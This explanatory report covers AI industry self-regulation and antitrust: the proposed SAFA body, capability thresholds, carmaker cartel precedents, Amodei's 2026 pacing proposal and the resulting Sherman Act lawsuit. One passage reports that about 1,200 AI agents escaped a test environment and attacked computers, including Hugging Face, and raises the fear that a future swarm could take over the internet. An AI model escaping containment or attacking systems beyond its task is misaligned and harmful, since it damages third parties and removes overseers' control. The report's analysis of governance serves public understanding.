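Critics who warn of regulatory capture in AI fear opposite outcomes. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, applied the term to Amodei's November plan because he expects rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. Others fear rules too weak to restrain those companies.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned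 companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the deference that high-status companies receive, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

These figures count how many experts raised each channel, so they don't measure how often companies succeed or how much they gain. The sample of 17 is small, and the interviews took place before anyone had planned SAFA. Still, the study suggests that a search only for lobbying or bribes would miss agenda-setting, the channel the experts raised most often. A body that writes the tests and defines the terms has a great deal of influence over the agenda.

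### Who defines "frontier"

李 reports that SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The founders could therefore help decide whether the rules applied to their own models and their rivals'. A low threshold would impose costs on smaller competitors, while a high one, or a benchmark that measured the wrong ability, could leave a founder's dangerous model outside the rules.

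The choice of measure can unintentionally favour a company. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, among other tests, to compare the general ability of different companies' models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token, or chunk of text, a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

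But models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, one in 2<sup>400</sup>. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens, it averages 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. If the other uses 200 tokens, it averages 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2<sup>2</sup>, or 4. The second model's lower perplexity makes it look far better, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring by character instead of by token would remove this distortion, but someone has to write that rule and pick the text. Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a model poses a particular danger, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

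Hassabis's plan to update the threshold as models improve creates a more serious problem. Suppose a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a benchmark can do severe harm in a cyberattack. This year the best model scores 70, and the body sets the threshold at 60. Two years later the best model scores 95, and the body raises the threshold to 85. A freely downloadable model that scores 75 would then be exempt, although it is more dangerous than any model the body tested in its first year. The exemption would apply whether or not better defences had reduced the danger in the meantime.

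Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have the cyber abilities of today's leading models, along with more dangerous biological and nuclear abilities. A threshold that rises as the leading models improve would stop covering such models just as they became widely available. A fixed threshold for each danger would keep covering them, but it would bring more small developers under the rules every year. The founders therefore cannot promise both to leave small developers alone and to test every dangerous model.

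### Who pays, and what testing costs

Losing one member firm would barely affect FINRA's budget, but if three founders funded SAFA equally, any of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving. SAFA's chief executive would have to consider that risk before failing a founder's model. Multi-year commitments, such as the three years of funding that the Frontier Model Forum requires, would reduce the risk, as would a levy required by law.

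Besides money, the developers would supply access to their models and the computing power needed for large-scale tests, much of which the larger technology companies own. Without cutting the body's budget, a company could hinder an inconvenient test by offering a limited version of its model or delaying access.

No fee for a SAFA review is public, so the figures here are invented. If a thorough review cost $5 million, it would take 0.0125% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $40 billion, and 10% for one with revenue of $50 million. Reviewing four releases a year would take 40% of the smaller developer's revenue.

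SAFA could instead charge in proportion to revenue, as FINRA partly does. A levy of 0.025% would raise $10 million from the larger company and $12,500 from the smaller, together enough to review one model from each. The smaller developer could easily afford this, but the larger one would pay more than 99% of the bill, and SAFA would depend on it even more. Protecting small developers from the cost therefore makes it more important that the developers who fund SAFA do not choose who judges them.

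The wait before release is harder to share fairly. If every developer waits 30 days, none loses ground, although all of them receive revenue a month later. Under a voluntary scheme, only participants wait. A developer whose new model would normally lead its market for four months would lose a quarter of that lead to any rival that skipped the review.

Developers who publish their models' weights have an additional difficulty. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix faults after release. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. To be fair, SAFA would therefore have to test open models with their safeguards removed. A closed model could then pass while an open model with the same abilities failed. That would favour SAFA's founders, who sell access to closed models, but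 the open model would in fact be more dangerous. To keep the confidence of open developers, SAFA would have to publish enough of its reasoning for them to check whether a model failed because of its danger or because the failure suited the founders.

### Objections from those outside

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs safeguards but, according to The Straits Times, disputes who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

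Cohere's later conduct supports his claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having rules. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November Cohere joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a declaration that commits companies to common technical standards and some independent testing. Six governments and ten companies signed, but Google and Meta did not.

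The founders give two answers to the charge that SAFA is a cartel. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards protect competition, because without them a developer that takes safety seriously loses business to one that does not. This is a sound reason to have common standards, but not to have three competitors write them. Hassabis points out that any organisation can become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and he promised open-source developers a place on the board. His answer would be convincing if SAFA had kept the board he proposed. As planned in September, however, SAFA had no settled membership rules, and Meta and many developers of open models were not due to be evaluated in the first round. They might also have no say in rules that could later apply to them.

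Zuckerberg and Huang objected to the federal version of the plan. Huang has also attacked the warnings behind it, telling a conference in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales, though this does not make Huang wrong. Hassabis replies that nobody knows what will happen and that caution makes sense when the uncertainty and the stakes are both so high. He would do better to make the narrower argument that tests can show whether a model can break into a power company's network, which people can want to know even if they don't believe AI will cause human extinction.

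The leaders of Meta and Nvidia helped to stop the executive order, and so removed the government supervision that could have protected Meta from rules written by its competitors. 李 does not describe an alternative that either man offered.

Sacks's complaint about expense is the strongest of these objections when applied to small, specialised models. He argues that a company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the many businesses adapting small models for their own use cannot. He was criticising Amodei's proposed law, and Hassabis had already tried to avoid this problem in July by exempting everything below the frontier. That exemption suits a bank that adapts a weak model to sort its post, but it would also cover small models with a dangerous speciality, which safety advocates have long warned about.

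Other critics think the companies should not regulate themselves at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution. The founders can reply that they asked for federal oversight first and did not get it. Amodei has since conceded the critics' main point, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

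## Carmakers who agreed to hold back emission controls

Aidan Gomez has accused AI companies of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. Carmakers have faced similar accusations when they cooperated on something the public wanted. The US government sued American carmakers in 1969 over their joint work on pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined two German car groups over their joint work on diesel exhaust.

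### The American patent agreement

Exhaust fumes caused about 60% of American air pollution at the time of the lawsuit, according to Time's *Autos*, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop controls together. They worked through their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Under an agreement dated 1 July 1955, they cross-licensed their patents on pollution devices, letting each company use the others' inventions.

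Much of this cooperation was real engineering. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), which revised the settlement of the case, lists well over a hundred technical papers from the late 1960s in an appendix. Ford wrote about exhaust reactors, for example, and Toyota about catalytic converters, which break down pollutants before they leave the car.

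In its lawsuit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the government alleged that the defendants had also conspired to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing the devices, and in buying patents from outsiders (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). Pop History Dig's *History of Smog* dates the alleged conspiracy from 1953 to 1969.

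Sharing patents can remove the reason to invent. A carmaker that spends years on a cleaner engine normally hopes to gain a lead over its rivals. If they can all use the invention at once, it gains no lead and need not fear that a rival will gain one. A promise to install devices only on an agreed date would make this worse, because a company that finished early would have to wait for the slowest. Outside inventors would also lose if carmakers valued patents jointly, because the carmakers would not bid against each other.

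No court decided whether the carmakers had agreed to hold back emission controls. A grand jury investigated them for 18 months without bringing criminal charges. The government then filed its civil suit, and after eight months of negotiation the two sides accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The carmakers did not admit liability. Several states, cities and counties tried to join the case, hoping for a judgment or an admission that would help them claim triple damages, but the judge refused to let them. In August 1970, Washington and 14 other states asked the Supreme Court to let them sue the same defendants (State of Washington, 1970).

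The 1969 decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The ban on a united front reduced the companies' information advantage over regulators. A regulator considering a stricter limit learns a lot if one carmaker says it can meet the limit and another says it can't. If they agree on a joint answer, the regulator may hear only what the least willing company will admit.

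In 1981 the Justice Department agreed with the carmakers to let restrictions lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected, and the judge cancelled the deal because the department had skipped the legally required public explanation and comment period. He also ordered the companies to describe their contacts with federal officials about the change. Such requirements help to prevent regulatory capture because an agency has to publicly defend its concessions to an industry.

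The version approved in 1982 allowed joint research and joint statements to regulators. It still banned agreements to delay installing devices, and agreements that stopped a company from filing its own statement. Anyone who asked could get a free licence to the older patents that carmakers had shared under the 1955 agreement. The restrictions were to expire after five years.

Official encouragement did not protect the carmakers from a lawsuit, and the White House's reported advice to SAFA's founders may not protect them from one brought by a later administration or a private plaintiff.

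### The AdBlue agreement

Diesel engines produce harmful nitrogen oxides. Many diesel cars remove them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, from a tank that the driver has to refill. In some driving conditions, more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the official summary of its decision. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km, so most cars would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres. The agreement therefore also discouraged cleaner exhaust, because a carmaker that used 2 litres per 1,000 km to clean more thoroughly would empty a 10-litre tank in 5,000 km.

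The companies signalled to one another that none of them would aim to do better than the law required. They also exchanged the tank sizes, ranges and assumed AdBlue consumption of particular models. As Euronews (2021) explains, this removed the threat that one carmaker would clean its exhaust better than the others.

Small tanks made cars lighter, which saved fuel and reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and they left room for other parts. The carmakers also argued that they wanted to make refilling convenient, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*. But each company could have weighed these advantages for itself, without assurances about how well its rivals would clean their exhaust.

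The companies never introduced uniform tanks. The tanks they used stayed much larger than those they had discussed, and on 1 October 2014 they accepted that they would not agree on a standard size. This was no defence, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains, because the Commission considered the agreement unlawful for its aim alone and did not have to show that anyone had carried it out. The decision is therefore poor evidence of how much pollution the agreement caused. The Commission did not examine whether the cars met emission standards. It found no sign that the companies had coordinated the illegal devices used to cheat emission tests, according to EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a copy of the Commission's press release.

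The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it was the first to reveal the cartel. Volkswagen came forward seven months later and had its fine cut by 45%, while BMW got no such reduction. The Commission also cut the fines by 20% because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on limits to technical development. Volkswagen complained that the Commission was "breaking new legal ground", according to WHDH's *Volkswagen and BMW fined $1 billion for running emissions cartel*. But the EU treaty expressly bans such limits, and all the companies admitted taking part in the cartel.

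This cartel would have been hard for outsiders to detect because it grew out of regular technical meetings. The Commission searched the carmakers' premises only in October 2017, almost two years after Daimler reported the contacts. Because the first company to confess gets immunity, every member of an industry body has a reason to report an illegal agreement before another member does. This gives authorities information they could not easily get by inspection.

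### What the carmakers could lawfully do together

According to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, acknowledged that the underlying cooperation had brought the cleaning technology to market quickly. Because the case was novel, the Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about eight parts of their work that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives the department's view and is not a formal decision.

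The carmakers had standardised the opening through which drivers pour AdBlue, so that any bottle or pump would fit. They had discussed quality standards for the fluid, which let its producers supply every diesel car that used it. Their joint specifications for parts set minimum requirements, and each company could demand more. They had developed dosing software together, but each company adapted it to its own models. They had concentrated their joint work on liquid systems while remaining free to develop and sell other technologies.

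The department accepted talks on the warnings that tell drivers to refill AdBlue, because customers were unlikely to choose a car by its warnings. It accepted planning for AdBlue supplies as long as the companies shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, aggregated form. The companies could also agree on a common position on future laws, but could not use those talks to coordinate their conduct in the market.

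### How a minimum becomes a maximum

An invented example shows why carmakers might want such an agreement. Suppose cutting emissions more than the law requires costs a company 5, and a cleaner car takes 15 in profit from a rival that meets only the legal minimum. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with both meeting only the minimum.

| | B meets the minimum | B cleans better |
|---|---|---|
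| **A meets the minimum** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −15, B: +10 |
| **A cleans better** | A: +10, B: −15 | A: −5, B: −5 |

A and B each earn more by cleaning better, whatever the other does. Both therefore clean better and end up 5 worse off, while the public gets cleaner air. A common minimum does not change this, because each company can still exceed it. If they also promise not to exceed it, the minimum becomes a maximum, and each company saves 5 while the public loses the cleaner air.

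Immediate patent sharing can have the same result without that promise. If B can copy A's device at once, A pays 5 to develop it and wins no customers. But sharing also spreads existing devices faster, so its overall effect depends on whether companies keep enough reason to invent new ones.

### Signs of a standard and signs of a cartel

The two cases suggest six questions to ask about an agreement between competitors. The American examples of cartel behaviour are conduct that the government alleged or the court restricted, not conduct proven at trial.

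| Question | Sign of a standard | Sign of a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Can a member go further? | Specifications for parts set a minimum | Carmakers signal that none will clean better than the law requires |
| Do customers choose by this feature? | Rarely, as with refill warnings | Yes, as with the distance between refills |
| Can outsiders use the result? | Any AdBlue bottle fits the opening | Members share patents only among themselves |
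| What information do members exchange? | Anonymous totals | Details of particular models |
| Who decides the timing? | Each company | Members agree when to install a device |
| Can a member speak to regulators alone? | Yes, even if there is also a joint statement | No, members give only a joint answer |

Members' freedom to exceed the agreed standard matters most, because without it competition cannot improve on that standard. But this freedom has less effect if members know each other's plans in detail. A company that knows its rivals don't plan to do better has little reason to do better itself, even if it never agreed to hold back.

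### A shared capability threshold

Suppose several AI developers adopt the same threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses it if novices complete a difficult laboratory step 30% of the time with the model's help, compared with 10% without it. The developer must then add stronger safeguards before release. A developer would go further by acting earlier, perhaps at 20%, or by adding safeguards the rule does not require.

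This agreement looks like a standard if each developer may do either. It starts to resemble the AdBlue agreement if members also assure one another that nobody will act below 30%. They might want to give that assurance because strict safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate requests from biologists. A developer that acted at 20% might lose those customers but attract hospitals or governments that wanted a safer supplier, and its rivals would then have to respond.

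Developers outside the industry body should have access to the same test, on the same terms, as its founding members, even if part of the test is too dangerous to publish. Each developer should also remain free to tell the government that the 30% threshold is too high.

Sharing information is harder to handle, because members who exchanged scores for unreleased models would learn how capable a rival's next product was and roughly when it might arrive. Anonymous totals would avoid this but would not show whether a particular rival's safeguards were adequate. An auditor could report whether they were without passing on scores or release plans.

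A minimum can also become a maximum without collusion, if each developer separately decides that 30% is all that customers or officials expect. Antitrust law would probably not apply. The industry body could reduce the problem by publishing which members go beyond the minimum and by lowering the threshold when the evidence supports it.

### Slowing a hazardous product

The comparison with carmakers fails when AI developers propose to slow development itself, because they would be holding back the product that creates the hazard, not a safety technology as the carmakers agreed to do. A 2026 proposal to slow development jointly has already drawn an antitrust lawsuit.

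The figures in the table can also describe AI developers if "cleans better" is changed to "releases a riskier model sooner". Each developer again gains by moving first, although both would be better off if neither did. The companies have the same reason to make an agreement in either case, but one between carmakers deprives people of cleaner air, while one between AI developers might prevent a disaster. Developers who agreed to slow down could also still be more careful than their agreement required, whereas the German carmakers gave up the freedom to clean emissions better than agreed.

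A slowdown can still do harm. A delayed model might also have helped doctors or people defending computer networks, and a pause can protect the market leader from a challenger. Companies can give a respectable reason for a restriction that mainly suits them, as the German carmakers could by pointing to their lighter cars. Someone outside the agreement would need to check that developers were using the delay to make their models safer.

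Developers could instead ask a government to order the slowdown. In its letter, the Commission accepted joint positions on future laws, and the 1982 American judgment allowed joint statements on proposed standards. If the government then imposed the slowdown by law, developers would not need an agreement among themselves.

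## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development together, and the lawsuit against it

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow the improvement of their models together, which he calls "pacing the frontier". Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for Elon Musk's xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to such a slowdown.

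### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because developers use it to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. About 1,200 agents escaped from a test environment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet.

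He does not want to halt training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have studied those dangers. Researchers can study them now, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, the value of a slowdown depends entirely on the safety work developers do during it.

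To check that developers do this work, Amodei would put outside evaluators, such as METR, inside each company. They would have desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks. Unlike those supervisors, who work for a government that can penalise the bank, METR can only report what it finds.

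Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR receives some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine adds that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Accenture's fee seems the more serious problem, because Anthropic pays it directly.

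The next step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before training it further or releasing it. Companies might also restrict the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI.

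Amodei knew some of this might be illegal. He asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He thinks regulating every American frontier developer would work better than voluntary coordination. But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

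Finally, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for an agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One possibility is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown, which gives China a reason to distrust the offer.

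### How others replied

Altman wrote the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), which describes the three as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. These statements were not a joint plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's steps, and Musk did not mention a policy.

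OpenAI also took a different view of the law. Altman wrote that the company did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He and Amodei may disagree less than this suggests, because Altman seems to have meant work to assure the public that developers meet safety requirements, while Amodei wanted protection for talks about the pace of development.

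Employees had raised the problem earlier in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei links to in his essay. The letter appears to be the July statement that Tom's Hardware attributes to the leading labs. That statement's signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

David Sacks, the president's adviser, answered Amodei and Altman with "go ahead", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they have selfish reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to huge lawsuits and because customers prefer predictable models. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

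Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators from common limits, which would also bind its competitors. It considers the promise credible because admitting evaluators requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality.

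### Why neither company slows alone

Sacks's advice assumes that a company can afford to slow down by itself. In the following invented example, it can't. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or slow down. If both race, each earns 50. If both slow down, each earns 55, because they spend less on training. If only one races, it earns 80 by taking customers from the other, which earns 20. A disaster would cost each company 100. Its probability is 20% if both race, 15% if one does, and 5% if both slow down and use the time for safety work.

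When both race, each company expects 50 minus 20% of 100, or 30. The table gives the results for every combination.

| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A: 30, B: 30 | A: 65, B: 5 |
| **A slows down** | A: 5, B: 65 | A: 50, B: 50 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect 30, although each would expect 50 if both slowed down. They could agree to slow down, but each would then gain 15 by cheating, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty greater than 15.

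Under the agreement, customers would wait longer for better models. Suppose this costs them 30 in total, while a disaster would cost the rest of society 1,000. Reducing the risk from 20% to 5% is worth 150 to the public, which gains 120 overall. But suppose the companies slow down and do no safety work, so the risk stays at 20%. Each company still expects 35, which is 5 more than if both raced, and the public loses 30. The companies profit from both agreements, and the two could be identical on paper, so an antitrust court has reason to be suspicious of either one.

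If each company would lose 400 in a disaster instead of 100, each does best by copying the other. If both race, each expects to lose 30. If only one races, it expects to gain 20 and its slower rival expects to lose 40. If both slow down, each expects to gain 35. A company that could see its rival slowing down would therefore slow down too, without a penalty or a promise. Embedded evaluators who published their findings could then achieve much of what Amodei wants without an agreement on pace.

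Anthropic similarly wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

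A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express summarises, extends this kind of analysis to a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If this is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China could do more for a joint slowdown than export controls.

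Companies sometimes slow down alone, as Sacks advised. By 30 November Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It had also begun to wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

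### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model does not break it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can then try to show that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

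Per se illegality applies to agreements that almost always harm competition, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or limit output. The plaintiff need only prove that the defendants made such an agreement, and the court does not consider their reasons. A promise by competitors to release fewer or less capable models, or to release them later, looks like a limit on output. Holland & Knight observes that a court would view a collective promise to slow development very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

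Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that it did not do so in their profession. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants had jointly refused new cases until the government raised their fees. The Court condemned the boycott per se, although better pay might have improved representation for the poor.

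AI developers could reply that the engineers were protecting their own customers, who could have paid more for a better engineer, while an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. Felstead thinks this difference might make a court more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court, because a losing defendant pays three times the damage and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

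Competitors also cannot escape antitrust law simply by sitting on an official board. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists. It ordered non-dentists, who charged less, to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that such a board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A state official who does not compete in the market must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. If a state such as California let a board of AI developers decide when models were safe to release, the board would need the same supervision to be immune.

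### Five kinds of cooperation

Safety cooperation ranges from warning a rival about a flaw to agreeing not to build a model. No court has ruled on any of these activities among AI developers, so the ranking in the table is a judgement based on the older cases and enforcers' statements.

| Activity | Antitrust risk | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Companies exchange technical facts, not business plans |
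| Using common tests | Low | Rivals do not see one another's unreleased results |
| Setting common thresholds | Moderate | Each company chooses its own response |
| Agreeing on release dates | Very high | Competitors decide together when customers get products |
| Agreeing to limit training | Very high | Competitors decide together what products will exist |

Companies that share vulnerabilities have the clearest protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies' exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law if they are for cybersecurity purposes. Those terms cover a flaw in a bank's software more clearly than a technique for getting biological weapons advice from a chatbot, so Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests adding AI to the law by name. Sharing can still create antitrust risk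 if it excludes rivals. aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, cites a legal argument that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme, could violate Section 1 because only its members could use the Mythos model.

Common tests can help competition because they let customers compare different companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would draw regulators' attention. An outside auditor could test unreleased models for both companies instead.

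The antitrust risk of common thresholds largely depends on who sets them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model code. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, even though many governments adopted the code. Developers of closed models could similarly vote for a threshold that only open models failed. Developers would face less legal risk if they published the evidence for a threshold and let outsiders vote on it.

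An agreed release date is hard to defend because it may have nothing to do with safety. If two developers promise to release nothing before 1 March, one whose model is ready and safe in January still has to wait. Under a rule that each model must first pass a test, the release date depends on when the model passes, but developers who wrote the test together would still be jointly deciding what stays off the market.

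Limits on training act earlier, since a cap on computing power restricts which models developers can build. Researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offer the most detailed proposal. Under their proposal, when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

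Felstead finds that the legal risk of this scheme depends on how firmly it binds the companies. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract to pause, a court might treat it as illegal per se. In a middle option, each company contracts separately with an auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still keeps another's product off the market. The terms that would make a pause work, such as notice to rivals and penalties for cheating, would also prove an agreement in court.

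An older promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If a safety-conscious rival was close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most work), OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but to assist the rival it would almost certainly need the rival to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement.

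### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They filed the case on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. According to CBS News, they claim that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis confirmed their agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that they trace the start of the coordination to the July statement. They say slower progress harms them by making their subscriptions less valuable.

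Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The complaint includes Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver, which helps the plaintiffs argue that he knew the law was an obstacle. It also includes Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which helps them argue that OpenAI meant to go ahead regardless.

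The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Public support for the idea of pacing does not show that anyone accepted a particular limit. If the July statement is the employees' letter, its signatories may have had no authority to commit their companies.

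The plaintiffs can draw some support from an older case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors complied, and the Court inferred an agreement because each had known that the plan needed the others' participation. The plaintiffs could describe Amodei's essay as a similar invitation and the replies as acceptances. But the distributors had also carried out the plan, whereas the plaintiffs filed their complaint only six days after the essay.

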